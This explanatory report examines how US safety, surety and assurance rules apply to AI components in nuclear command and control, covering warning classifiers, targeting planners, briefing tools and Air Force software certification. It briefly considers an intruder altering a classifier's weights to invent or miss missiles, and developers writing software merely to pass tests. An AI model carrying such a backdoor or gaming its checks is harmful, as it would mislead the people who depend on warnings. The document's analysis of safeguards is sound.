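# Safety, surety and assurance of AI in nuclear command and control

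## What nuclear command and control does, and what safety, surety and assurance mean

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the American term for the people, procedures and equipment that detect an attack, support a leader's decision and transmit orders to nuclear forces. Every nuclear-armed state needs some equivalent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) gives an estimate of more than 200 ground, space and airborne systems in the American version, which belong to the Air Force, the Navy, the Army, the combatant commands and other parts of the Department of Defense.

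Artificial intelligence could be used at many points in this arrangement. Software might judge whether sensor readings show missiles or harmless objects, or draft options for the people who advise a president. Somebody has to judge whether the software is fit for the job. American rules use several words for that judgement (safety, security, control, assurance and the less familiar "surety"), and officials don't always use them in the same way. The government classifies the directives that govern command and control most directly, so the public vocabulary comes mostly from rules about the weapons themselves and suits bombs better than warning software.

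### From the sensor to the crew

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its handbook on nuclear matters, gives a public outline of the American sequence. The first step is surveillance, in which radars and infrared satellites around the world detect and report missiles, aircraft and events in space. The second is correlation, in which staff and computers combine the sensor data with intelligence about anything that might be hostile. At the warning step, automated displays show the event, and operators check with the sensor sites whether the information is valid. The next step, assessment, is an estimate of how likely it is that an attack is in progress. For North America, this estimate rests on sensor data and the judgement of one officer, the commander of the North American Aerospace Defense Command, which the United States and Canada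 run jointly. The commander of US Strategic Command, the headquarters for American nuclear forces, validates missile warnings for other regions.

The department looks for reports of the same event from two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as a radar and an infrared satellite. Sunlight reflected off a cloud, for example, might fool an infrared sensor but would not produce a radar echo.

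The President, the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff then receive the assessment in an emergency conference. Only the President can authorize the use of nuclear weapons. Advisers brief him on what a strike would likely achieve and on its diplomatic, strategic, operational and legal consequences, and he may consult allies if the crisis allows. If he orders a strike, the order goes to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, which sends it to the forces. If an attack destroys the fixed command centres, two kinds of aircraft can take over. One E-4B is always ready to take off within minutes. The E-6B relays orders to submarines, bombers and missile control centres, and can itself launch the Minuteman III land-based missile.

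The chain ends with a crew. The Air Force's *Nuclear Surety* (2020) allows a commander to depart from a particular safety rule in an emergency, but not to expend a nuclear weapon before an authentic execution order arrives. The last part of the chain also carries what Air Force rules call critical signals, which help activate or disable a function that readies a weapon for use.

The Department of Defense chapter doesn't say how long these steps take, but the missile's flight time limits the total. An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive, and one fired from a submarine near the coast may take half that or less. If the President wants to act before the warheads land, everything from surveillance to the crew's last action has to fit within that time. Outsiders can only guess how the minutes are divided, but more time spent on correlation leaves less for the President,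 which is much of the appeal of automating the early steps. The department does disclose how long it expects nuclear effects to disrupt some communications. The disruption could last anywhere from minutes to hours, possibly longer than the whole warning period.

### Always and never

The Department of Defense handbook chapter *Nuclear Surety* contains what engineers call the always/never requirement. A nuclear weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the President has authorized it, and must never detonate anywhere else or for any other reason.

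Designers try to meet both halves through the weapon's hardware. They put the parts that can fire the weapon behind a barrier that keeps out stray electrical energy, such as lightning. Two switches called stronglinks control the path through the barrier, and each opens only for its own pattern of long and short electrical pulses. One pattern represents human intent, and a person has to enter it because the weapon does not store it. The other usually comes from a sensor that recognises the flight path of a weapon on its way to a target. The weapon also needs a part called a weaklink in order to fire, and engineers design this part to break early under heat or shock. In a fierce fire, the weaklink fails before the stronglinks do, which leaves the weapon inoperable.

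Each of these devices supports the "never" requirement, but it must also work properly for the weapon to meet the "always" requirement. If a weaklink breaks too easily, rough handling could disable a good weapon, but if it holds too long, a stronglink might fail first. Other safety features add weight and bulk. For example, some warheads don't use insensitive high explosive, which resists shock and heat, because it is heavier and bulkier than the conventional kind. The Air Force calls the tension between "always" and "never" the "usability paradox". A weapon has to be usable enough to convince an enemy, yet not so usable that one person or one mechanical error could set it off.

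Warning systems have the same problem. Suppose a system reduces its observations to a single score *s* and reports an attack when *s* is above a threshold *t*. The chance of a false alarm is the probability that *s* > *t* when there is no attack. The chance of a missed attack is the probability that *s* ≤ *t* when there is one. As long as some harmless events score higher than some real attacks, raising *t* reduces false alarms but increases misses, and lowering it does the reverse. Only better information, which separates the scores of real attacks from those of harmless events, can reduce both errors together.

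A second sensor adds information, but designers must still trade false alarms against missed attacks. As an invented example, two independent sensors might each have a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 1% chance of a miss. If the system reports an attack only when both sensors agree, false alarms drop to 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand, while misses rise to 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. If it reports an attack when either sensor does, false alarms rise to about 2% and misses drop to one in ten thousand. The lower false-alarm rate in the first case holds only if the sensors' errors are independent. If the same software processes both feeds, a single fault can make both sensors appear to agree, which raises the false-alarm rate back towards 1% or higher. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and a classifier that reads radar and infrared data together is an obvious possible source of one.

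The always/never requirement does not rule out a launch that a president orders because of a faulty warning, and this matters a good deal for AI. The order is still authorized, so the codes are correct, the stronglinks open as they should, and every safeguard on the weapon works to specification. A warning component therefore needs its own requirement that it always report a real attack and never report one that isn't happening.

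### Safety, security, control and surety

*DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (Department of Defense Instruction 3150.02, 17 December 2024) gives the official definitions. Safety is the use of engineering and management principles to "protect nuclear weapons against the risks and threats inherent in their environments", within limits of operational effectiveness, time and cost. Security is protection against theft, loss of custody, sabotage and unauthorized access or action. Control covers the measures that direct nuclear forces to rule out unauthorized use, and those that keep or restore physical control of the weapons.

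Surety covers all three. The department defines it as the policies, procedures, controls and actions that ensure "no nuclear weapon incidents, unauthorized detonation, or degradation of weapon effectiveness". The last item reflects the "always" requirement, so a measure that made a weapon harder to steal but also less likely to work would be good for security but bad for surety.

Safety alone carries no such condition. The Department of Defense handbook sharply distinguishes reliability, which depends on what must work, from safety, which depends on how things fail. A weapon that could never fire would be perfectly safe. Weapons must be reliable in "normal environments", the conditions planners expect in storage, transport and wartime use. They must be safe in those conditions and also in "abnormal environments" such as a crash, a lightning strike or a shipboard fire, where nobody expects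 them to keep working.

The instruction has four surety standards. They call for positive measures (design features, safeguards and procedures that exist expressly for safety, security and control) to:

1. prevent a weapon in an accident or incident, or one that a crew has jettisoned, from producing a nuclear yield;
2. prevent deliberate pre-arming, arming, launching or releasing, except on emergency war orders or at the direction of competent authority;
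3. prevent inadvertent pre-arming, arming, launching or releasing in all normal and credible abnormal environments;
4. prevent unauthorized access or actions, "by physical or digital means", that may lead to the loss of a weapon or to its unauthorized pre-arming, arming, launch or release.

Only the standard on access is new. The Air Force document of 2020 has the other three in the same words, but its fourth requires only "adequate security". Deborah Rosenblum, a Department of Defense official, said in the department's announcement, *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, that the standards had not changed in substance since 1960 and that the department was updating them for digital threats. "Digital means" includes logical access to hardware, firmware and software, yet the glossary still defines unauthorized access as close physical proximity to a weapon. An intrusion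 over a network would therefore have to be covered by the words "unauthorized actions".

The new wording also did not take effect immediately. Under the Department of Defense instruction, the older rules apply until the department publishes rules implementing changes to the standards and the armed services revise their own rules. It is also unclear whether the standards cover warning systems. The instruction defines a nuclear weapon system as the weapon, its means of delivery and their associated support, with no mention of warning sensors, and it refers the surety of command and control to a classified directive.

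The Pentagon's glossary defines the key verb "prevent" as minimising the possibility of an undesired event, with no absolute assurance that the event won't occur. The Department of Energy, which designs and builds the warheads, takes "prevent" to imply absolute assurance in its *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), but acknowledges that nobody can guarantee this. Its *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2015) gives the same caution about "ensure". The Pentagon's glossary has no entry for "ensure", even though its definition of surety relies on the word.

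The Departments of Defense and Energy both set numerical limits on the probability of a premature detonation for warhead design. For hands-on work with nuclear explosives, the Department of Energy requires a positive measure that interrupts each credible path to an unintended detonation, and a second, independent measure in case the first fails. It wants its contractors to remove a hazard altogether if they can. If they can't, they should use engineered features, preferably passive ones, and rely on procedures last. If the same ranking were applied to NC3, a classifier would count as an active measure because it has to run correctly to protect anything. It would rank below a physical barrier, which protects by being there.

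Terminology varies between offices. The Air Force lists the parts of surety as safety, security and reliability at one point and as safety, security and control at another. The Department of Energy uses "use control" to mean allowing timely authorized use while blocking or delaying unauthorized use. What it means for a component to "meet surety requirements" therefore depends on which office set the requirements.

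### Assurance

Safety and surety are properties that a system has or lacks, regardless of what anyone knows about it. Assurance is justified confidence that the system has them, based on evidence that other people can examine. For example, a bridge can be sound even if no engineer has inspected it. An inspection gives drivers a reason to trust the bridge but does not make it stronger.

The Department of Energy's orders now define "system assurance" in a similar way, as the justified confidence that a system functions as intended and is free of exploitable vulnerabilities, whether introduced deliberately or by mistake, at any time in the system's life. The department took this definition from a 2010 NATO engineering guide. The department's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2009) defines surety but has no entry for assurance. The other definitions here are American, and other nuclear-armed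 states may distinguish the terms differently.

The department also uses "assurance" for other things. "Digital assurance" is a set of practices and controls for software, processors, memory and similar technology. "Nuclear Enterprise Assurance" is a programme to stop adversaries from subverting weapons or the plants and tools that produce them. These activities should produce justified confidence, but a contractor could complete every step of a digital assurance plan and still find that the evidence justifies very little confidence.

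The confusion extends to the definition of surety. In 2015 the department counted three parts. The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2024) adds digital assurance as a fourth "aspect of surety", alongside safety, security and use control. The current edition (2026) lists four parts in its requirements but three in its glossary. The three-part list is better, because counting assurance as part of surety treats the grounds for a belief about a system as a feature of the system, and makes assurance easy to treat as a checklist item. Those grounds usually appear in a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

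### What a learned component is

All of these terms are older than machine learning, which makes them harder to apply. In ordinary code, a programmer writes the rule, such as reporting a launch if the infrared signal stays above a set level for a set number of seconds and the object then climbs at a certain speed. A reviewer can read that rule, trace it back to a requirement and test values on either side of each limit. A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from training on data. The programmer writes only a general formula, *f*(*x*; *w*), where *x* is a sensor reading and *w* is a large set of adjustable numbers called weights, and a procedure for adjusting the weights. Training searches for the weights that make the average error as small as possible over a set of examples labelled with the right answers. For readings unlike those examples, the output is whatever the weights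 happen to give. No line of the program contains the rule for "missile", so a reviewer can check every line and still not know how the component will treat an unfamiliar reading. New training data or a small change to the weights can alter its behaviour without any change to the code. Written code also fails, sometimes badly, but an engineer can usually locate the fault and correct it.

### One classifier, three verdicts

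A hypothetical missile-warning classifier reads tracks from radars and infrared satellites and scores how likely each one is to be a hostile missile. In trials, it produces few false alarms and misses few missiles. Its supplier sends new weights several times a year, and a disloyal employee or an intruder in the supplier's network could alter them before delivery. Because nobody has data from a nuclear war, the trials don't include sensors half blinded by earlier detonations, wartime levels of jamming, or a mass salvo with decoys.

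The glossary defines safety in terms of protecting weapons, so read literally it hardly applies to a classifier. If safety also covers a component's part in an inadvertent launch, the classifier is provisionally safe in peacetime, but its safety in war is unknown. The trials are decent evidence about routine peacetime conditions. It would be wrong to dismiss war as a rare exception, because the Department of Defense handbook counts wartime employment among a weapon's *normal* environments.

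The classifier fails on surety, which requires security and control as well as safety. Good trial results don't make up for an open route for tampering. An attacker who wanted a war could make the classifier report missiles that aren't there, and one who planned a first strike could train it to miss a particular missile, which would weaken the American response without tampering with any weapon. For the weapons themselves, the Department of Energy already requires measures against malicious content from suppliers and assessments of whether anyone has subverted components or code, and this classifier would fail a comparable rule.

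Assurance requires evidence for a specific claim. There is no evidence that the classifier works in wartime, so there is no assurance that it does, even though it might work very well. The claim that it works in peacetime seems better supported, but the evidence applies only to the weights that the testers tried. If someone can swap those weights, the trial results may describe a component that is no longer in use. The vulnerability therefore weakens the grounds for believing that the classifier is safe, even if no one exploits it.

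Suppose the military closes the hole by keeping its own copy of the tested weights and refusing any update that an independent team hasn't tested and signed. That removes the main objection on surety, and the peacetime evidence counts again. But when analysts discover that the classifier misreads a new missile, the correction has to wait for the independent team. The Department of Defense instruction covers such conflicts in general terms by forbidding officials to decide a question of safety, security or control without weighing the effect on the other two. Nobody would yet know whether the classifier is safe in war. If somebody built a realistic wartime test and the classifier failed it, the verdict on safety in war would change from unknown to unsafe. Assurance would go up, because officials would then have good grounds for believing they shouldn't use the classifier.

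## Finding where an AI component sits and which rules reach it

The missile-warning classifier would fail on surety, but its supplier could argue that the surety rules don't apply to it. That depends on what the classifier connects to and who acts on its output. The strictest public rules for American nuclear software cover the path between a crew's controls and a weapon, but most interest in AI is in earlier steps, when people are still working out what is happening.

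Budgets are little help in locating the AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of $154 billion for sustaining and modernising NC3 from 2025 through 2034, but its figures cover whole programmes, such as satellites and aircraft, and don't separate out AI. Contracts, officials' remarks and press reports are better evidence.

### Where AI is in use, funded or proposed

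Some of the clearest evidence of AI components is in sensor processing. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes machine-learning software that the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 for the US Space Force, which runs the American warning radars and satellites. The software is meant to reduce false tracks by using an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. This evidence does not show whether operators now use the software.

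Missile defence is moving the same way. Space Systems Command, which buys equipment for the Space Force, wants space-based tracking and interceptors "integrated with Artificial Intelligence", and in late 2025 and early 2026 it awarded 20 agreements to 12 companies under its interceptor programme. These systems are not part of NC3, but some warning and tracking radars serve both missile defence and NC3. I infer from this that software the military buys for missile defence could inform a nuclear warning.

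The evidence is weaker for attack assessment, when officers judge whether an attack is in progress. The Congressional Research Service describes a system that combines the warning data and says the military upgrades it from time to time, but does not mention machine learning. The nearest evidence is a plan that the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for adopting commercial technology, announced in September 2026. According to Agahi, the unit wants software that combines satellite, radar and other intelligence data and finds connections that analysts might miss. Such software would do part of the assessment, but nobody has shown that its output will reach the commander who makes the formal estimate.

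Intelligence analysts already use AI in conventional war. The defence researchers Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks (2026) that the Pentagon had used it for intelligence analysis and planning in recent operations, most notably in Iran. The Brennan Center reports that military leaders credit Project Maven, which sifts drone and satellite footage, with much faster targeting, but it warns that many claims about how well such technology works remain untested.

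The same methods could be used to watch another country's nuclear forces. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* gives the example of Rhombus Power, which has a $200 million Air Force contract for an AI platform for "strategic decision making" and reportedly also tracks North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government client. The magazine infers that the company's forecasts could guide "left of launch" operations, which are strikes, cyberattacks or sabotage against missiles before they are fired. The contract is on record, but the nuclear role is partly the magazine's inference.

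One Rhombus product made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which about 25,000 (78%) were accurate. This figure is a poor guide to performance in nuclear warning because it combines easy and hard predictions and doesn't separate false alarms from missed events. A product could reach 78% and still miss every launch that mattered. The company's officials say the product helped to calm tensions between India and Pakistan when it identified activity at Pakistani bases that others could have mistaken for preparations to use nuclear weapons.

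The evidence on force planning and targeting also comes from conventional war. In Iran, the American military used AI to identify potential targets much faster than before. The case for nuclear targeting is an inference from general policy. Machi (2026) reports in *Pentagon Reveals New AI ‘Acceleration’ Strategy* that the Pentagon plans to integrate AI across all military functions, which would include nuclear planning. Scharre and Depp think AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" to other uses, which is a reason to be cautious about this inference.

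On decision support, General Anthony Cotton said as head of US Strategic Command that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" and would keep a human in the loop. He was describing an intention, which could cover anything from a better display to a program that drafts options. The Pentagon has also given its staff general AI tools through a platform called GenAI.mil, according to Dnes.bg's *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?*, a Bulgarian report on an article by the analyst Erin Dumbacher. An officer could use such a tool to prepare a nuclear briefing, but this is only a guess.

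The evidence for AI use is weakest in network management. Officials have discussed integrating nuclear and conventional command systems and using commercial systems. A mixed network would need software to reroute messages when links fail, and machine learning might suit that task, but no contract or official statement here supports that inference.

Cyber defence, by contrast, is the one nuclear use of AI that Scharre and Depp say is making progress. Congress requires a cyber defence plan based on actual threats and an annual assessment of how well NC3 would withstand a cyberattack. Both requirements give commanders a reason to try AI, though neither mandates it.

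### What AI might improve

Agahi argues that missile-warning analysts may struggle to get through the volume of satellite and radar data fast enough in a crisis, and that AI software could combine the sources and give them a clearer picture. Faster processing would also give a president more time to decide before an incoming missile lands.

Accuracy matters more than speed. A filter that discards doubtful tracks reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. Northrop's software could improve on this if it picks up differences in speed or shape that existing systems ignore. Agahi also suggests comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. The extra information might reduce both kinds of error, although a new type of missile would have no earlier signature to match.

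AI might also help operators find broken equipment. Technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms, and software that recognises unusual readings could warn operators that a sensor may be faulty. But jamming or a nearby nuclear explosion would also produce unusual readings. If developers trained the software only on peacetime faults, it might wrongly report a sensor fault during a real attack.

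The argument for cyber defence is similar. NC3 networks probably carry fairly regular traffic in peacetime, so software that learns the usual pattern could notice an intruder sooner than a person would. This is a safer place to begin than attack assessment because the software doesn't have to judge whether a war has started. The risk grows if operators let the software cut connections on its own, because a crisis would change the traffic suddenly and the software might block a link that commanders need.

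### Russia, China, Britain and France

Automation in nuclear command is older than machine learning. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, so that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. According to people who worked on it, the leadership would switch it on in a crisis. Sensors would then monitor Soviet territory for signs of nuclear explosions, and the system would check whether contact with the military's General Staff had been lost. If both conditions held, authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets, which in flight would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

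Perimeter was semi-automatic because those officers still had to act. Engineers could write down its conditions in advance, so it is evidence that a nuclear power was willing to automate part of its command system, but not that Russia uses learned components. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, mentioned Perimeter in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* to show that the issue is not new. The discussion also covered the view that Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States doesn't. People who hold this view often argue that Russian leaders have more cause to fear a first strike that would kill them before they could give an order. Outsiders don't know whether Russia has since added machine learning to Perimeter or to its warning network.

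China agreed with the United States in November 2024 that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement covers only that decision, so China could keep to it and still use AI for warning, intelligence or targeting. China is still building its early-warning system, and engineers find it easier to design learned software into a new system than to fit it into an old one. This makes it plausible that the Chinese system would include such software, but it is not evidence that China has a programme to develop it.

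Britain and France have made a similar commitment to human control. Britain's radar at Fylingdales is part of the American warning network, so a learned component in that network could affect what British leaders see, even if Britain never bought one. Both countries keep missile submarines at sea that could retaliate after an attack, so their leaders have less need to act on a warning alone. A faulty classifier would therefore put them under less pressure than it would an American president.

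### Where the Air Force draws the line

The most detailed public rules for American nuclear software are in Manual 91-119, the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020). The manual applies to software that handles data to target a nuclear weapon, to prearm or arm it, to launch or release it, to authorize or monitor its use, or to make it safe. It also covers some test equipment, and software that only interfaces with something on the list. The Space Force has to follow the manual until it publishes its own rules, so a warning system is not exempt just because the Space Force runs it.

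The manual's chapter on critical signals clarifies the list and makes it much narrower than it looks. Without that chapter, "target" could describe most planning software, and someone might stretch "monitor" to include a warning satellite.

A critical signal is an action or transfer of information that helps activate a function that readies a nuclear weapon for use, or that helps disable one for safety. It begins with human intent, which the manual defines as an authorized person's action to engage that function. On a bomber, for example, a crew member might operate a control to prearm a weapon. The signal then passes through processors, software and wiring to the weapon. Other critical signals include entering the code that unlocks a weapon, arming it, launching or releasing it, and checking the target's location before the fuze can work. A "safing command", which returns the weapon to a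 safe state, is also a critical signal. The manual treats human intent as implicit in that command, so the system can send it without waiting for a person.

A component on this path matters for safety if it is designed to interpret what the signal means, or if it can alter the signal in a way that wrongly activates a critical function or stops the system from returning to a safe state. The second condition doesn't apply if the receiver can check that the signal is intact and valid. The Department of the Air Force gives the example of a converter that changes an encrypted prearm signal from one digital form to another. The converter can't interpret the signal or usefully change it, so it has no safety impact.

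An AI network manager that only chose routes for encrypted signals might pass for the same reason. If it could delay a safing command, it would count as nuclear critical software. Delaying a valid launch signal would undermine the "always" half of the always/never requirement, but this test would not identify that problem because it covers wrongful activation and failure to return to safety.

The manual also has rules to protect human intent. Software may send the final launch or release signal only after people have given two distinct affirmations that nobody could make by accident. Once they have done so, for example by authorizing and prearming the weapon, software may send the signal automatically. One human action must be enough to withdraw consent at any point before launch or release. Designers should also avoid any system that goes ahead unless a person stops it, such as one that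 prearms a weapon automatically if the operator does nothing. These rules protect the link between what a person does and what the weapon does, but they don't cover whether the person has accurate information, so a crew that acts on a false warning can still satisfy all of them.

The manual's treatment of aircraft mission planning shows the limit most clearly. The manual requires target data to be protected as a critical signal once it is in the weapon system. But the software that produced the data needs no nuclear safety design certification, because the operator "establishes human intent" by entering it. If a planner gives the wrong coordinates and an officer enters them exactly, the weapon system will still protect them as a critical signal.

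This exemption is reasonable for a planner that works like a calculator, whose results an officer can check against a map. It is less convincing for a learned planner that has compared thousands of routes and targets. The officer still decides whether to enter the plan, but may have no practical way to tell whether it is good.

Certifiers also have to know that a component exists. Under the Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Certification Program* (2020), which the service last changed in March 2026, units may use only nuclear-certified items in nuclear operations. The process starts when a program manager, the official in charge of a purchase or upgrade, files a statement describing the item and its possible effect on certification. Specialists then either set requirements or reply that no certification is necessary. A manager who buys a general writing assistant for an office has no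 obvious reason to file a statement, so staff could start using the tool in nuclear work without a specialist having reviewed it.

Air Force certification may extend beyond what Manual 91-119 covers. Past Air Force rules also required certification for items that could degrade "command, control, and status reporting". Those items might include a network manager, although the phrase may refer only to control of the weapons themselves.

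### What the classified rules may add

The Department of Defense surety instruction cites a classified directive for command and control that could fill the gap, the department's *United States Nuclear Weapons Command and Control, Safety and Security* (2017), or Directive S-5210.81. Its public page gives little more than the title, the date and an office to contact for a copy.

Other public documents give some indication of how far the directive reaches. The Department of Defense's *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control System Support Staff (NSS)* (2013) links an earlier edition of the directive to the parts of the department responsible for the command-and-control system's functions. A U.S. Air Force policy directive implements both S-5210.81 and a separate instruction on the NC3 system, S-3730.01. The separate instruction might be a more natural place for rules about warning software. The President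 and the Bomb's *National Security Decision Directive 281* describes a Reagan-era order on nuclear command and control. The order's public text covers government activities that support military operations, which is broad enough to include warning, but the government has redacted several sections, and later orders may have changed the policy.

Calling equipment a weapon system doesn't by itself bring it under the surety standards for nuclear weapon systems. The U.S. Air Force groups its NC3 communications equipment as a weapon system in its own right, the AN/USQ-225, but a communications network fits the Pentagon's definition of a nuclear weapon system only if it counts as support for the weapon or its means of delivery.

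Public sources therefore don't show whether S-5210.81 covers warning software, whether it treats learned components differently from written code, or what evidence it requires. The directive dates from 2017, before today's language models, but a general rule about safe software could still apply to them.

Congress has addressed AI directly but left a similar gap. A policy statement in the defence act for 2025 says that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. It mentions how weapons function, the validation of messages from command authorities, and positive human action in carrying out a president's decision, but not bad information that reaches the president before he decides.

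### Three components on the map

The warning classifier sits between the sensors and the officers who assess an attack. It sends no data to arm or launch an American weapon and carries no critical signal, so the supplier is probably right that Manual 91-119 doesn't cover it. The classified directive may cover it, and other offices may examine it even if nobody certifies it. The Department of Defense's test office must report independently on tests of how well command-and-control systems would survive in contested conditions. The National Security Agency provides cybersecurity for systems that handle information about nuclear weapon systems. These checks could find a way to tamper with the classifier, but they would not necessarily show how often it mistakes a harmless object for a missile.

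A targeting planner for bombers falls just outside the manual's scope if it proposes targets and routes that an officer reviews and then enters into the aircraft, because the mission-planning exemption fits this case. If engineers connected the planner directly to the aircraft, so that nobody entered the data, the reason for the exemption would disappear and the manual should apply. The manual would probably also cover a planner that supplied target data to Minuteman missiles, because the planner would handle data used to target a nuclear weapon and the exemption mentions only aircraft.

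A language-model briefing tool is further from the weapon. It might summarize intelligence reports and draft options for the president's advisers, with no connection to weapon software. If a summary left out that another country's bombers were taking part in a scheduled exercise, the advisers could mistake the flights for preparation for an attack. That omission might do more harm than many faults in certified software, but the manual would not cover the tool. If staff later used it to fill in the codes or instructions sent to the forces, the manual could cover the same model, because it might then be processing data to authorize a weapon's use.

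### How far upstream the rules should reach

In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams argues that the debate over AI in command and control is too narrow. In her view, AI is already entering intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support, where it could affect how leaders interpret warnings and judge an adversary's intentions. She argues that human control protects less than it seems to, because a leader may depend on AI assessments or have no time to question them. Williams also points out that many developers of advanced AI don't understand nuclear operations and many nuclear officials don't understand advanced AI.

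Her examples of AI in use come from conventional wars in Ukraine and Iran, so they support her claim about military work in general better than her claim about nuclear forces. But her point about influence doesn't depend on where the software was bought or who else uses it. In a left-of-launch operation, for example, a forecast might persuade commanders to destroy a launcher with conventional weapons. Nobody would arm or launch an American nuclear weapon, so Manual 91-119 would not apply to the decision, but the country attacked might respond with nuclear weapons.

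It is hard to know where to stop when regulating everything that influences a leader. Dnes.bg reports Dumbacher's worry that a deepfake could convince the leader of a nuclear-armed state that an enemy is about to strike first. A president could see such a video on his own phone, and no certification office can review everything he sees. Certification also takes time, so extending it to every intelligence tool could delay repairs to the software that most needs them.

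One workable limit would be to cover any component whose output reaches the assessing commander or the president's advisers during an attack warning, when they have little time to check it by other means. This would include the classifier and a briefing tool that advisers used during the emergency conference. The same tool could write a routine weekly summary without nuclear certification, because analysts would have days to find its mistakes.

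## Certifying learned software under the nuclear weapon rules

Manual 91-119 probably doesn't cover the missile-warning classifier. But it contains the most detailed public procedure for certifying American nuclear software, so an office that wanted to certify the classifier could sensibly start with it. The procedure would be compulsory for a learned targeting planner wired directly into a bomber. However, the procedure assumes that a programmer wrote down what the software does, which isn't true of a neural network.

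Four groups take part in certification. The system program office, which buys and maintains the weapon system, is responsible for compliance. A developer, often a contractor, writes the software, and a separate group of verifiers checks it. The nuclear weapons safety branch of the Air Force Safety Center decides which checks are necessary, approves the plan for them and rules on any faults.

### From a critical signal to a line of code

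The program office begins with the critical signals, which help ready a weapon for use or make it safe. It traces each one from the person who starts it to the function it activates. It lists every component along the way, what that component could do to the signal, and what protects the signal. The Department of the Air Force wants enough detail to show which signals a later software update might affect.

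The verifiers then write safety objectives, which are high-level goals taken from the program's certification plan. They break each objective into requirements specific enough to check, and use those requirements to design their tests and tools. They must show that every requirement in the plan leads to an objective, so that nothing goes unchecked, and that every objective comes from the plan. The developer keeps its own trace from the safety rules down to the smallest unit of the software, typically a single function.

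As a hypothetical example, one objective for a bomber might be that its computer sends no prearm signal unless a crew member has acted. A derived requirement could be that the routine sending the signal first checks the consent switch. A verifier can find that routine, read the line that checks the switch, and run the routine with the switch on and off. If the line is missing, the developer knows where to add it.

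Certification depends on people being able to read the code. The verifiers must evaluate the software at the source-code level, and may use design documents and models as aids but not as the sole basis for a verdict. All the source code should be intelligible and easy to audit, including code generated by another program. The verifiers must also run the software because, according to the manual, this is more likely than inspection to expose odd behaviour in a complex system. They do the final checks on the production hardware or a proven equivalent, using data that represents real operations.

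### Three kinds of verification

The safety branch can require three kinds of check, which differ in what the verifiers look for and how independent they must be of the developer.

| | Cross-check analysis | Analysis and technical evaluation | Regression testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Show that the software meets its safety requirements, does nothing unintended and contains no sabotage | Show that the software meets its safety requirements | Show that an update has not disturbed certified functions |
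| Typical software | Software that starts, alters or validates a critical signal | Software that carries targeting data, supplies navigation data or tests weapon components | Updates that leave the nuclear code unchanged |
| Who does it | An independent organisation | An independent organisation | The developer, or a group the program office chooses |
| Test procedures | The verifiers write their own to look for sabotage | The verifiers may borrow the developer's | Shared with the developer |
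| Protection of the check itself | Special measures against sabotage | Standard industry security | Standard industry security |

Cross-check analysis and technical evaluation must be done by verifiers who are independent of the developer. The verifiers can't work for the same company as the developer. If both are in government, their chains of command may meet only at the head of a major command or agency. A person who leaves the verifiers can't join the developer's team on the same program for at least three years. The verifiers sign nondisclosure agreements and get most of their tools from the original suppliers. When they report a fault, they leave out anything that would reveal how they found it, so that the developer can't write software merely to pass the test. Machine-learning researchers keep test data away from developers for the same reason.

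At the end of both checks, the verifiers should rebuild the software from its source code and compare the result, bit for bit, with what the developer delivered. A match shows the software that will run was built from the source code they read.

Under one rule, a component that supplies navigation data may not need a technical evaluation if the weapon system combines at least two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as an inertial system and a radar. But the software that combines the sources would most likely need a full cross-check analysis. The missile-warning classifier also combines two kinds of sensor, so by the same reasoning it should face the strictest check.

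### What the code may and may not do

Software that goes through either of the independent checks must follow many design rules. It may not modify its own instructions or those of another application. It may not contain the prearm pattern in a directly usable form, and may assemble the pattern only after an operator acts. It may not repair a damaged prearm signal or authorization code, except by exact mathematical error correction. Language models readily turn a garbled string into a plausible one, so a briefing tool built on one could easily break this rule if staff began using it for codes.

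The developer must list the faults that could affect a critical signal and set maximum rates for those the system can recover from. The software must detect such a fault before the fault can do irreversible harm, and must tell the operator. If the software can't recover, or if it detects an unauthorized change to its code while running, it must stop all critical signals and return to a known safe state.

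A warning classifier has no safe state equivalent to a weapon staying unarmed. If it shuts down during an attack, officers may miss the attack, and if it keeps running with a fault, it may report an attack that isn't happening. Anyone who applied the manual to warning software would have to write new rules for these failures.

The coding rules are stricter than those for most commercial software. Developers can't leave unused code in the program, let it request more memory after it has started, or use global variables, which any part of a program can change. New applications should be in Ada, C or C++, and must have the same memory layout every time they run. Software that cancels signals or makes a weapon safe can't use random execution or anything else that makes the order of its steps unpredictable. The manual's preferred way to find unused code is statement coverage, in which testers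 record which lines run during their tests. A line that never runs may just be unnecessary, or someone may have hidden it there.

### Whether a new edition covers machine learning

The manual's last public change was in August 2022, and its text doesn't mention artificial intelligence or machine learning. Segura's *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria* reports that the Air Force Safety Center brought together more than 80 specialists for three days to rewrite it. They wanted to keep up with "emerging technology" and cyber requirements and to give programs more flexibility. Air Force Materiel Command's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025) dates the session to June 2025 and says publication was expected later that year.

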